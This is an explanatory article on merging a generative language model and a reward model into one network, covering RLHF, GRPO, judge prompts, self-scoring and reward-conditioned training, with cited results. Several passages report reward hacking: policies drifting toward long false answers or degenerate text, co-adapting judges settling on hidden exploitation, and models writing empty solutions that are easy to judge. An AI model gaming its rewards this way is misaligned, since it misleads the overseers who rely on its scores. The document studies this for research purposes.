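# Merging a generative language model and a reward model into one system

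## What a language model and a reward model do, and how they can be merged

Merging a language model with a reward model means using one neural network both to write responses and to score them. Developers usually use a separate network for each job. A language model generates text, while a reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use the two together in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the scores derive from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known in 2022 through ChatGPT.

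Researchers at OpenAI tried using one network as both the language model and the reward model in 2019, but gave up. Since 2024 there have been several more proposals and experiments, and large released models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 score some of their own outputs during training.

### From next-token prediction to a trained policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

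π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model when it generates text.

Pretraining on web text tunes these probabilities to predict the next token, so a model with only this training continues the text it is given, even when a user wants an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After an opening about the president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Developers usually correct this in three steps. They first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human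 comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's responses.

Each comparison is a preference pair, made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI work mentioned above, first asked people to score responses out of ten, which would seem to give more information. But two good labelers often used the scale differently, and the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's newer outputs. The team switched to asking which of four responses was best. Even then, two labelers picked the same response only 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 25% by chance.

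A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small across all the pairs:

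loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss approaches zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and grows when the order is wrong. The probabilities and the loss depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

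In *RM-Bench*, a test set for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had one reward model score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy that falsely said "entanglement" instead of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. Reinforcement learning against that reward model would push a policy toward the long false answer.

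This is one reason why the objective for the policy has a second term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's own responses to them. π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The reward model was trained on responses typical of the starting model, so its scores can be trusted only for similar responses. In one experiment, Ziegler's team rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, and the continuations broke down into strings like "easily easily easily".

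### GRPO: scoring within a group

For some years the usual algorithm for this objective was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It needs one more network, a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect so that the algorithm can tell a good response from a lucky prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with an average. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes an "advantage" for response i:

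Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four responses score 8, 6, 6 and 4. Their mean is 6, so the deviations are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The squared deviations average 2, which makes the standard deviation 1.41. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update then makes every token of the first response more likely and every token of the last one less likely. The middle two affect the update only through the KL penalty, which GRPO adds directly to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, and its developers soon applied the method to a much larger released model, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

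As with Bradley–Terry, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 18, 16, 16 and 14 give the same four advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 give +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 too. When a model scores its own responses, being uniformly too generous does no harm, because only the order and relative spacing of scores within a group matter. But if the model can barely tell four responses apart, the small and possibly random differences between their scores produce advantages as large as clear differences would. If it gives all four the same score, the policy gets no training signal from them. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The first group then gets +2, 0, 0 and −2, and the nearly tied group gets only +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1.

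GRPO does not depend on where the scores come from. They can come from a separate reward model, from a rule that checks an answer against a known solution (a verifiable reward), or from the policy itself.

### Close relatives, kept apart

Ziegler's team argued that a reward model has to understand language, so theirs started as a copy of the same language model that the policy started from, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They added only a randomly initialised linear layer, with about 1,280 weights, that turns the model's final embedding into a single score. The embedding is a vector of 1,280 numbers that represents the text the model has read.

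This is still the common design. Such a layer is called a reward head, and a model that outputs one number through it is a scalar reward model. The alternative is a generative reward model, which writes its judgment as text so that software can extract a score. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common kind is "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model prompted to evaluate responses. Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to do worse than scalar ones on tests of scoring accuracy. This matters because several ways of merging depend on generative reward models.

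The two networks have much in common, and Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train them as a single network with more than one head, but none of the attempts worked. They hoped that training on text generation would improve the scoring, that a reward model trained alongside the policy would be harder to exploit, and that one pass through the network could serve both purposes. They had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model, but two million training episodes for the policy. To preserve the network's ability to score through that much policy training, they had to reuse the same labels many times, and the model overfitted to them.

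That imbalance reflects a wider mismatch in how the two models are trained. The reward model learns from a ranking loss on labeled pairs, while the policy learns from its own samples, in far larger quantity and usually in smaller steps. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model's learning rate was twenty times the policy's. A frozen reward model also gives the policy a fixed target, so a rise in average reward can only mean that the policy's responses have changed. When one set of weights does both jobs, each update to the policy also alters the scoring, and the same response may later get a different score. Ziegler's team had a milder form of this problem when they retrained a separate reward model during policy training. They found the system hard to debug and recommended freezing the reward model while each batch of policy training ran.

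Keeping the language model and reward model separate also has drawbacks, and memory use is the easiest to measure. PPO keeps four models loaded: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu et al., 2023) estimated that full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 220 gigabytes of GPU memory, even with one example per batch. GRPO removes the value model but keeps the other three.

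A frozen reward model also becomes outdated, because it learned from an early policy's responses and has to judge those of a later one, which may be better, stranger or both. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this a "competence mismatch" in *URPO*, which trains one model as both "player" and "referee". How much it matters seems to vary with the task. When Ziegler's team kept collecting labels and retraining the reward model during training, people preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with a frozen reward model about two-thirds of the time. Retraining made no difference on the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style. *DeepSeekMath* later noted that an old reward model may not suffice for the current policy, and retrained its own on fresh samples mixed with 10% of the older data. Mathematical accuracy improved, mostly in the first round.

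Recent work treats the updating as routine. *J-Zero* (2026) adapts its judge alongside the model that solves the tasks, aiming to keep the judge suited to the latest solver. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench also rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on a new, less visible form of this exploitation.

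The last drawback is wasted data. In the two-network pipeline, the preference pairs train only the reward model, and the instructions train only the policy. Lu and colleagues see this as a missed opportunity because they think learning to tell good answers from bad should help a model write good ones, and vice versa, though whether it does is an empirical question.

### Four ways to merge

The simplest way to merge the two is to give a language model a judge prompt, which instructs it to score or compare responses. Lambert reproduces a well-known one from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, ignore the order and length of the two answers, explain its view briefly, and finish with A, B or C, where C means a tie. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so how well the model scores depends on its earlier training.

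Developers can also put ratings in the training text, so that each example is a single string containing a prompt, a response and a rating. Ordinary next-token training then teaches the model to produce all three. The model learns to score responses if the rating comes after the response. Putting the rating first instead lets a user ask for a response of a given quality, which is called reward-conditioned generation. This approach overlaps with using a judge prompt, because developers can also train a model on the scores it writes in reply to a judge prompt, as URPO does.

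Ziegler's team had tried adding a second output head in 2019, and Santacroce and colleagues got the approach to work four years later in a system they named Hydra-RLHF. Their network has one head that predicts the next token and another that outputs a reward. In the supervised stage they trained both heads at once on preference pairs, adding the next-token loss on the chosen response to one tenth of the ranking loss. At 7 billion parameters, the two-headed model did about as well as a version trained only to write. With GPT-4 as judge, it won 48.5% of comparisons against the other models in the study, and the writing-only version won 48.6%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the two-headed model did worse, winning 43.5% against 49.1% for the writing-only version. The researchers suspected that the smaller network lacked the capacity for both tasks. The imbalance that made the 2019 attempts fail did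 not arise, because each data point in this stage was a preference pair that fed both heads.

For reinforcement learning, they froze this shared network and added small sets of trainable weights, one for the policy and one for PPO's value model. With these additions switched off, the frozen network served as both reference model and reward model. The weights took up 16 gigabytes of memory, down from 53 in a version of PPO that also used such add-ons but kept separate base models. At 7 billion parameters, the resulting policy also won more comparisons than that version's, 55.5% against 50.7%, but at 1.3 billion it won fewer. When the policy and the value model had to share one set of add-on weights, the larger model's figure fell to 46.5%. Sharing trainable weights therefore hurt the larger policy, but because the test involved a value model, it is weaker evidence about sharing them with a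 reward model.

The remaining way is to compute an implicit reward from the probabilities that the model assigns to a response, which requires no scoring output. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) similarly sorts reward models into discriminative (with a scalar head), generative and implicit types. Each type can be a separate network or part of the policy.

### Three questions inside the word "merge"

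Papers use "merged" and "unified" for very different systems, including the ones described so far. These systems differ in whether the language model and the reward model share weights, whether generating and scoring text are both trained directly or training one also produces the other, and whether the model's own scores are used to train it.

| System | Shared weights? | Both skills trained? | Own score trains the writer? |
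|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, final version | No, two copies of one starting model | Yes, in separate networks | No |
| A chat model with a judge prompt, used only for testing | Yes | No, scoring gets no training of its own | No |
| Hydra-RLHF, by Santacroce and colleagues | Yes, apart from small add-ons | Yes | Yes, using a frozen earlier state |
| URPO, by Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, on open-ended prompts, using the current state |

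Sharing weights mainly affects memory use and engineering. Training both skills in one network tests the claim that judging and writing help each other. Most of the risk comes from training a model on its own scores, which can reinforce its mistakes. This can happen even if the policy and the judge share no weights during training, because a frozen copy of the policy used as a separate judge starts with the same blind spots. In the last two rows of the table, Hydra-RLHF keeps the fixed target of the old pipeline, so its scorer becomes outdated as the policy improves, whereas URPO gives up the fixed target so that the scorer can improve with the policy.

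## The 2024 proposal: a reward model made from a prompt

A judge prompt makes a language model work as a reward model without changing its weights. In *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) built a general framework around this kind of substitution and suggested using it to combine the language model and the reward model in one system. They gave the idea one paragraph in a list of future directions and ran no experiment on it. Other researchers have since tested most parts of the proposal.

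### Converting between prompts, rewards and training

The framework covers three ways to change what a language model does: training it, using a reward model to select or reinforce good responses, and adding instructions to its prompt. Cai and colleagues argue that each can be converted into either of the others, which makes six conversions.

Reinforcement learning converts a reward into training. For the usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, there is an exact formula for the best possible policy:

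π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, if one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7. Rearranging the formula gives the conversion in the opposite direction, from a pair of models to a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

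The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher. The remaining term, the log ratio, gives a usable reward for any two language models, even if neither was produced from the other by reinforcement learning.

Prompts fit into the same scheme. Adding a prompt z changes the model's distribution from π₀(y | x) to π₀(y | x, z), and developers can train a model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. If a prompt can do the work of training, and a trained model and its original together define a reward, then a prompt can define a reward too. (Going from a reward to a prompt leads to reward-conditioned generation.)

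While a language model works through a long problem, a process reward model can score its partial answers, so that software can drop the bad ones early. This improves reasoning but requires running several models at once. Cai and colleagues suggested that the language model could do this scoring itself. They cited GritLM, which combines text generation with text embeddings, as a precedent.

### Three ways to get a reward from a prompt

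The simplest construction in the paper is direct prompting, which uses an ordinary judge prompt z. The reward is the score s that the model writes:

r(x, y) = s, where s ~ π₀(s | x, y, z)

Taking only the written score throws information away, because the model assigns a probability to every possible score. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5 it gives the scores probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30. The most likely score is 4, so the model will usually write 4. The expected score is

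1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.30 = 3.8

A second response with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.05 would also get a written score of 4, but its expected score is only 3.1. A third, with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, would get a written 4 and an expected score of 4.4. In GRPO, three written scores of 4 would give the policy no training signal, while the expected scores give advantages of +0.06, −1.25 and +1.19, respectively.

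*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses from 1 to 9 on the test set RewardBench, 35% of the pairs tied on the most likely score. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better response 69% of the time, which helped raise overall accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. A finer scale, from 1 to 99, was not a good substitute, since Llama still tied on 24% of pairs and GPT-4o tied slightly more often than before.

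They also found that asking for an explanation before the score often made the score less accurate. Llama's expected scores were right on 79.3% of pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one. This is likely because the explanation follows one line of reasoning, which narrows the model's distribution over scores and removes the information that the expected score uses.

Contrastive prompting produces preference pairs instead of scores. The developer writes a good prompt z⁺ and a bad prompt z⁻, and the model responds to the same request under each:

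y⁺ ~ π₀(y | x, z⁺) and y⁻ ~ π₀(y | x, z⁻)

Software then labels y⁺ as the better response without anyone reading either. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method because two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes a model's judgment of which is better mostly noise. In one of the paper's examples, both responses helped a user smear someone, yet LLaMA-7B gave one a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than most of the probabilities it gave. The paper's good and bad prompts differed by as little as the words "harmless" and "harmful", so that the two responses would differ in harmfulness and little else.

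This removes the need for human labels but still requires a second network. Yang and colleagues used the pairs to train a separate preference model, which supplied the reward for PPO. To match the proposal for a single system, developers would have to use those pairs to train the language model itself to score outputs.

Contrastive scoring needs no new text at all. It measures how much more likely an existing response is under the good prompt than under the bad one:

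R(x, y) = log [π₀(y | x, z⁺) / π₀(y | x, z⁻)]

This is the log-ratio reward from the framework, with two prompts in place of two trained models. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 under the good prompt and 0.4, 0.05 and 0.6 under the bad one. Their log ratios are log 1.25 = 0.22, log 4 = 1.39 and log 1 = 0, for a total of 1.61. A running total is available after every token, so the method can also score partial answers.

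The score comes from *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024). They thought that writing verdicts was too hard for weak models. They had Llama 2 models generate pairs by contrastive prompting, scored the pairs with the log ratio, and trained the models on the result. On a set of safety prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, their 7-billion-parameter model beat one trained on written verdicts in 56% of comparisons and lost in 8%. It performed about as well as a model trained by reinforcement learning on human labels, winning 40% and losing 38%.

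The first of those results overstates what the scoring contributed, because the pairs also came from a different method. The full method won 30%, lost 17% and tied the rest of its comparisons with a version trained on the same kind of pairs without the score. The theory is also incomplete, since Liu and colleagues say it is hard to explain directly why the formula works and derive it by assuming that suitable good and bad prompts exist for any quality a developer might want.

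### What one network saves

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes of memory. A generative model and a separate reward model of that size therefore need 28 gigabytes for their weights, while a merged model needs 14.

A merged model can also reuse computation. For every token that a language model reads or writes, it stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, in a KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. A separate scorer has no cache for a new response, so it must process the whole text. If the user's prompt has 500 tokens, the response 1,500 and the judge prompt 20, a separate scorer processes 2,020 tokens. The merged model already has the first 2,000 in its cache, so it processes only the last 20 before computing the probabilities of the possible scores. That is about 1% as many tokens, although each of the 20 must still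 attend to the stored 2,000.

This works only if the judge prompt follows the response, because a token's stored vectors depend on all the text before it. If the grading instructions come first, or if the judge prompt puts two responses side by side, the model has to process at least one response again. Contrastive scoring also needs one or two further passes to get the missing probabilities, because the model wrote the response under at most one of the two prompts.

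In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the saving for a process reward model, the use Cai and colleagues had in mind. They estimate that a separate scorer the same size as the generative model roughly doubles the total computation. Their scorer is the generative model plus a small set of trained add-on weights, which are active only for a single scoring token at the end of the text. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens of text, one score took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 172.0 milliseconds for a scorer with the same design and training that read the text from the start.

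The cached scorer, which takes less compute, worked about as well as the uncached one. When the scores guided a search through partial solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.0% accuracy with the cached scorer and 66.6% with the uncached one. However, the method needs access to the generating model's cache, and if the model is hosted, only the company running it can provide that access.

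Add-on weights do not bring this saving automatically. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) notes that a conventional add-on keeps its own cache. The paper proposes a verifier that checks the safety of text while a model writes it. This verifier instead reads the writing model's cache and stores nothing for later tokens.

Scoring still takes compute, especially when the model explains its verdicts. The model writes one token at a time, so a 300-token explanation after a 1,500-token response adds a fifth to the tokens generated. Repeated verdicts add more. *FABSVer* (2026), a method for training models to check their own mathematics, calculates that writing k solutions to each of N questions takes N·k passes, and that adding m verdicts on each solution raises this to N·k·(1 + m). With eight solutions and four verdicts on each, that is 40 passes per question instead of eight. To reduce this, *FABSVer*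 has the model write the solution and the verdict together in one pass.

### Does a merged scorer match a separate one?

Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to score its own responses. The judge prompt asked whether the model would do better if it started over, and the score was the probability it gave to "No". An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the training labels by comparing pairs of Llama's responses. Manvi and colleagues then had Llama write 16 responses to each test prompt and compared several ways of choosing the best one. The tests were AlpacaEval, which compares responses to general requests with GPT-4's, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

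| Method of choosing | Win rate against GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | Accuracy (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one response only | 21.2% | 84.2% |
| Judge prompt without training | 24.4% | 86.7% |
| Separate scalar reward model | 33.2% | 87.7% |
| Trained self-scoring | 33.8% | 91.0% |
| ArmoRM, the source of the labels | 36.3% | 92.6% |

The merged scorer and the separate scalar reward model started from the same Llama model and learned from the same pairs, so the comparison is fair. The merged scorer was clearly better on mathematics. Its lead on AlpacaEval is too small to mean much, because the test has only about 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, the judge prompt alone gave about a quarter of the improvement that trained self-scoring gave, so most of the benefit came from training. That training relied on a separate reward model, though the finished system could run without one.

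Manvi and colleagues also trained the model on truncated responses so that it could score unfinished ones. In one test, the model started 16 responses, scored them after 128 tokens and stopped the 12 with the lowest scores. This cut the average number of tokens generated per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220 and lowered the win rate only slightly, from 33.8% to 33.2%.

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, tested the merger during reinforcement learning. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters. It practised on MATH problems and received a verifiable reward for each correct answer. This produces a large supply of solutions already marked right or wrong, which developers normally use only to improve the writer. Sareen and colleagues also used them to train the same network as a judge. After each solution came the question "Is this solution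 correct? Answer Yes or No", and the network learned to give the right reply. The combined objective was

J = J_RL + λ · J_verify

J_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. J_verify is the average log probability of the right reply, over equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and λ sets the weight of J_verify. A solution's score is the probability of "Yes". This scoring method comes from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which proposed training one model on both solutions and verdicts.

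During training, the reward for the model that wrote the solutions came only from checking its answers, not from these scores. The scores were used afterward to choose among many solutions, usually by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A simple majority picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.7 to 0.6.

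The main baseline was a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the judging objective, and given the same judge prompt. With 512 solutions per problem, the jointly trained model was 4% more accurate on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, and it matched the baseline with as little as one thirty-second of the computation. The gain was more than 10% on graduate-level physics questions, which it had not trained on. The paper's abstract gives a gain of over 20% on MATH, but of the two MATH figures, only the 4% has a stated test set and number of solutions.

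Sareen and colleagues also compared their design with other kinds of scorer. A separate verifier trained on solutions from the same run was about as accurate as the merged one, so sharing the weights had little effect on judging accuracy. Adding a second output head to the network made it worse at both solving and judging. PPO's value function could also rank solutions, but less well.

Sharing weights sometimes made the model worse at solving problems. With GRPO, raising λ improved verdict accuracy from about 50% to about 80%, but the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from about 54% to about 35%. With a related algorithm, Leave-One-Out PPO, the verdicts improved by the same amount, and the model solved the most problems when λ was around 1. At that setting, it solved more problems on the first attempt than the same model without judging practice. This supports the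 idea that learning to judge can help a model write, but the GRPO result shows that it doesn't always help.

### Prompt wording and weak judges

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a reward made from a prompt may depend on the prompt's wording, and warn that changing a small part of a prompt can reverse a model's output. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested the effect of the scoring scale by asking several models to score text on five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, each scale gave the best agreement with human ratings at least once, so no scale was a safe default. Using some labeled examples to choose the scale worked better than fixing it in advance. The study did not test rewordings of the instructions.

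*JudgeMoE* measured agreement between scales by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the scale therefore changed how the texts ranked. GRPO would cancel the effect of a wording change that raised every score equally, but it would pass changes in ranking on to the policy.

Training reduces the problem because the model then needs to answer only the one judge prompt it was trained on. The prompt's wording still matters during training. Manvi and colleagues found that with a poorly designed prompt, the model started answering every request with a one-word verdict, even when the request didn't ask for one. They prevented this by stating in the prompt that the model should answer only "Yes" or "No".

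The other objection is that weak models judge badly, and the evidence supports it. On RewardBench, where guessing is right half the time, Wang and colleagues measured 88.0% accuracy with GPT-4o's expected scores, 79.3% with Llama-3.1-8B's and 72.1% with Mistral-7B's. In Sareen and colleagues' experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts were no better than chance until the judging objective had enough weight.

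Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the problem shrinks as models grow. They trained versions of LLaMA-7B on contrastive pairs and others on pairs that a model had judged, then asked people to compare their helpfulness. When LLaMA-7B had also made the pairs, the contrastive version scored 5.88 and the other 3.12, out of a combined 9. When the larger LLaMA-30B made them, the scores were 4.51 and 4.49. The larger model's verdicts were therefore about as useful as the contrastive labels, which needed no judging. A separate problem is that even a capable judge may favor its own responses.

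For small models, the practical choice is to train the judge, which later systems do by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model judges its own solutions and earns a reward when its verdict matches a check against the known answer. *V₁* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. According to the paper, if the training includes pairs in which both solutions are incorrect, the model may start writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, because those are the easiest to judge correctly.

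## Ratings written into the text, before or after the response

When developers put ratings into the training text instead of relying on a judge prompt, the order of response and rating decides what the model learns. This is because the probability of a response y and a rating s together, given a prompt x, splits in two ways:

π(y, s | x) = π(y | x) · π(s | x, y) = π(s | x) · π(y | x, s)

A model trained with the rating after the response learns π(s | x, y), so it can score responses. If the rating comes first, the model learns π(y | x, s) and can generate responses conditioned on a chosen rating. Because both orders describe the same joint distribution, a model trained in one order can in principle also do the other task, though with more computation.

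### Rating last: LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) put the rating after the reply in training text for a family of Google dialog models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a pretrained model, and others marked whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Each mark became a training string. For the context "What's up?" and the reply "not much", one string ended with the word SENSIBLE and a 1, another with INTERESTING and a 0, and a third with UNSAFE and a 0. The training loss on these strings covered only the final digit, so they taught the model to rate replies. The model learned to write replies from other strings, where the loss covered only the reply.

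To answer a user, LaMDA writes several candidate replies and computes the probability of the desired rating on each attribute. Each rating takes only a few more tokens. Software drops the candidates with a safety prediction below a threshold and ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, and another has 0.75, 0.8 and 0.4. The first wins by 3.55 to 3.45. With equal weights, the second would win by 1.95 to 1.65.

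LaMDA's ratings also affected how it wrote. Thoppilan's team had LaMDA rate 2.5 million turns of public dialog from its pretraining data, kept about 800,000 that it rated well, and fine-tuned it to write them.

Crowdworkers judged the replies of the largest model at three stages:

| Share of replies | Pretrained only | With self-rating and filtered data | Final version, with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
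| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The pretrained model also chose among 16 candidates, using their probability and length, so the improvement did not come just from having a choice. But the second stage changed both the ranking and the writing, and these figures don't separate the two effects. Increasing the pretrained model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised its safety score only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while the finished 2-billion-parameter version reached 93.8%. The comparison has no separate scorer trained on the same labels, so it shows that one model could both write and score responses, but not what sharing the weights contributed.

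### Rating first: asking for a reward

For the opposite order, Cai and colleagues give a general training objective. A reward model scores existing pairs of prompts and responses, and a function z turns each score into text, such as "Helpfulness: 5". Training then makes each response more likely after its own score:

maximise E[π(y | x, z(r(x, y)))]

Bad responses can stay in the data because they are correct examples of what a low score means. After training, a user or developer puts a high score in the prompt. The method replaces reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training, but it still needs a reward model to label the data.

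The objective only imitates examples, and never checks whether the model's own responses earn the reward that the prompt requested. Cai and colleagues' second option, a meta-reward, does check:

r̂(x, y, s) = −|s − r(x, y)|

Here s is the requested reward. If s is 3, a response with a reward of 3 gets a meta-reward of 0, while responses with rewards of 1 and 5 both get −2. Reinforcement learning can then maximise the meta-reward instead of the usual reward. If s is always the highest possible reward, the meta-reward equals the ordinary reward minus a constant, so the method becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

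In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used reward-conditioned training to make GPT-2 less toxic. The model wrote continuations of 85,000 prompts, and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored them. The researchers sorted the continuations by score into five equal groups and put a different reward token at the start of the input for each group. The model trained on all five groups, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original GPT-2. It then wrote new continuations after the least toxic group's token, and these joined the pool for the next round of sorting and training.

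The team sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt and measured how often at least one was toxic. The figure was 52.0% for the original GPT-2, 4.4% after PPO and 3.5% after Quark. On story-writing prompts from another dataset, the figures were 61.0%, 4.8% and 1.8%. Human raters saw a smaller difference between PPO and Quark. On the first set of prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On the story prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

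Keeping the low-scoring groups helped the text stay fluent and varied. When the model trained only on the top group, toxicity on the validation prompts fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the ratio of unique word pairs to text length also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43, and the text became much less fluent. Lu's team suspected that the model had overfitted to the top group.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, introduced the ratings earlier, during pretraining. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information or follow Python's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the team put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. When they prompted the model with the "good" tag, its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with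 0.0141 after standard pretraining.

Korbak's team also tried removing low-scoring documents. This was effective at reducing unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. The tags let the model learn from bad text without imitating it by default. The tagged models did slightly better than models with standard pretraining on two tests of language ability, but worse on a test of writing working code.

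Adding the tags early in pretraining also helped. On the personal-information task, where lower scores are better, tagging throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013, while tagging only the second half gave 0.0018. Tagging only the last tenth of the data widened the gap. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on toxicity with tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

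### Several rewards at once

Users may want qualities that conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and may weigh them differently. Reinforcement learning usually handles this by maximising a weighted sum of rewards, which requires a new policy for each set of weights. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a single 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow requests for several rewards. They put each training example's reward scores, rounded to one decimal place, between the prompt and the response.

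Few examples in the original data scored near the top on both rewards, so after the first stage of training, the team had the model write 20,000 more responses. They requested the maximum score on every reward except one, which they set at random. Reward models scored these responses, and software removed those that fell below a threshold on every reward. The model then trained on the remaining responses and the better original examples.

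To use the model, a person gives each of the N rewards a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A weight of at least 1/N requests the maximum for that reward. A smaller weight w requests

N · w · (maximum − minimum) + minimum

Suppose two rewards each range from −2 to 2 and have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The target scores in the prompt are 2.0 for the first reward and 2 × 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 0.4 for the second. A simpler rule that scaled every target in proportion to its weight gave worse results.

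On dialog and summarization tasks, the single model reached better combinations of rewards than PPO did. It took 153 GPU hours with two rounds of the second stage, against 1,477 for PPO, but the PPO figure covers five policies, one for each set of weights, at an average of about 295 hours each. A developer who needs only one set of weights would therefore save about half the GPU hours, rather than nine-tenths. The tests used the same reward models that had labeled the training data, so they show how well each method raised those models' scores. People might have ranked the responses differently.

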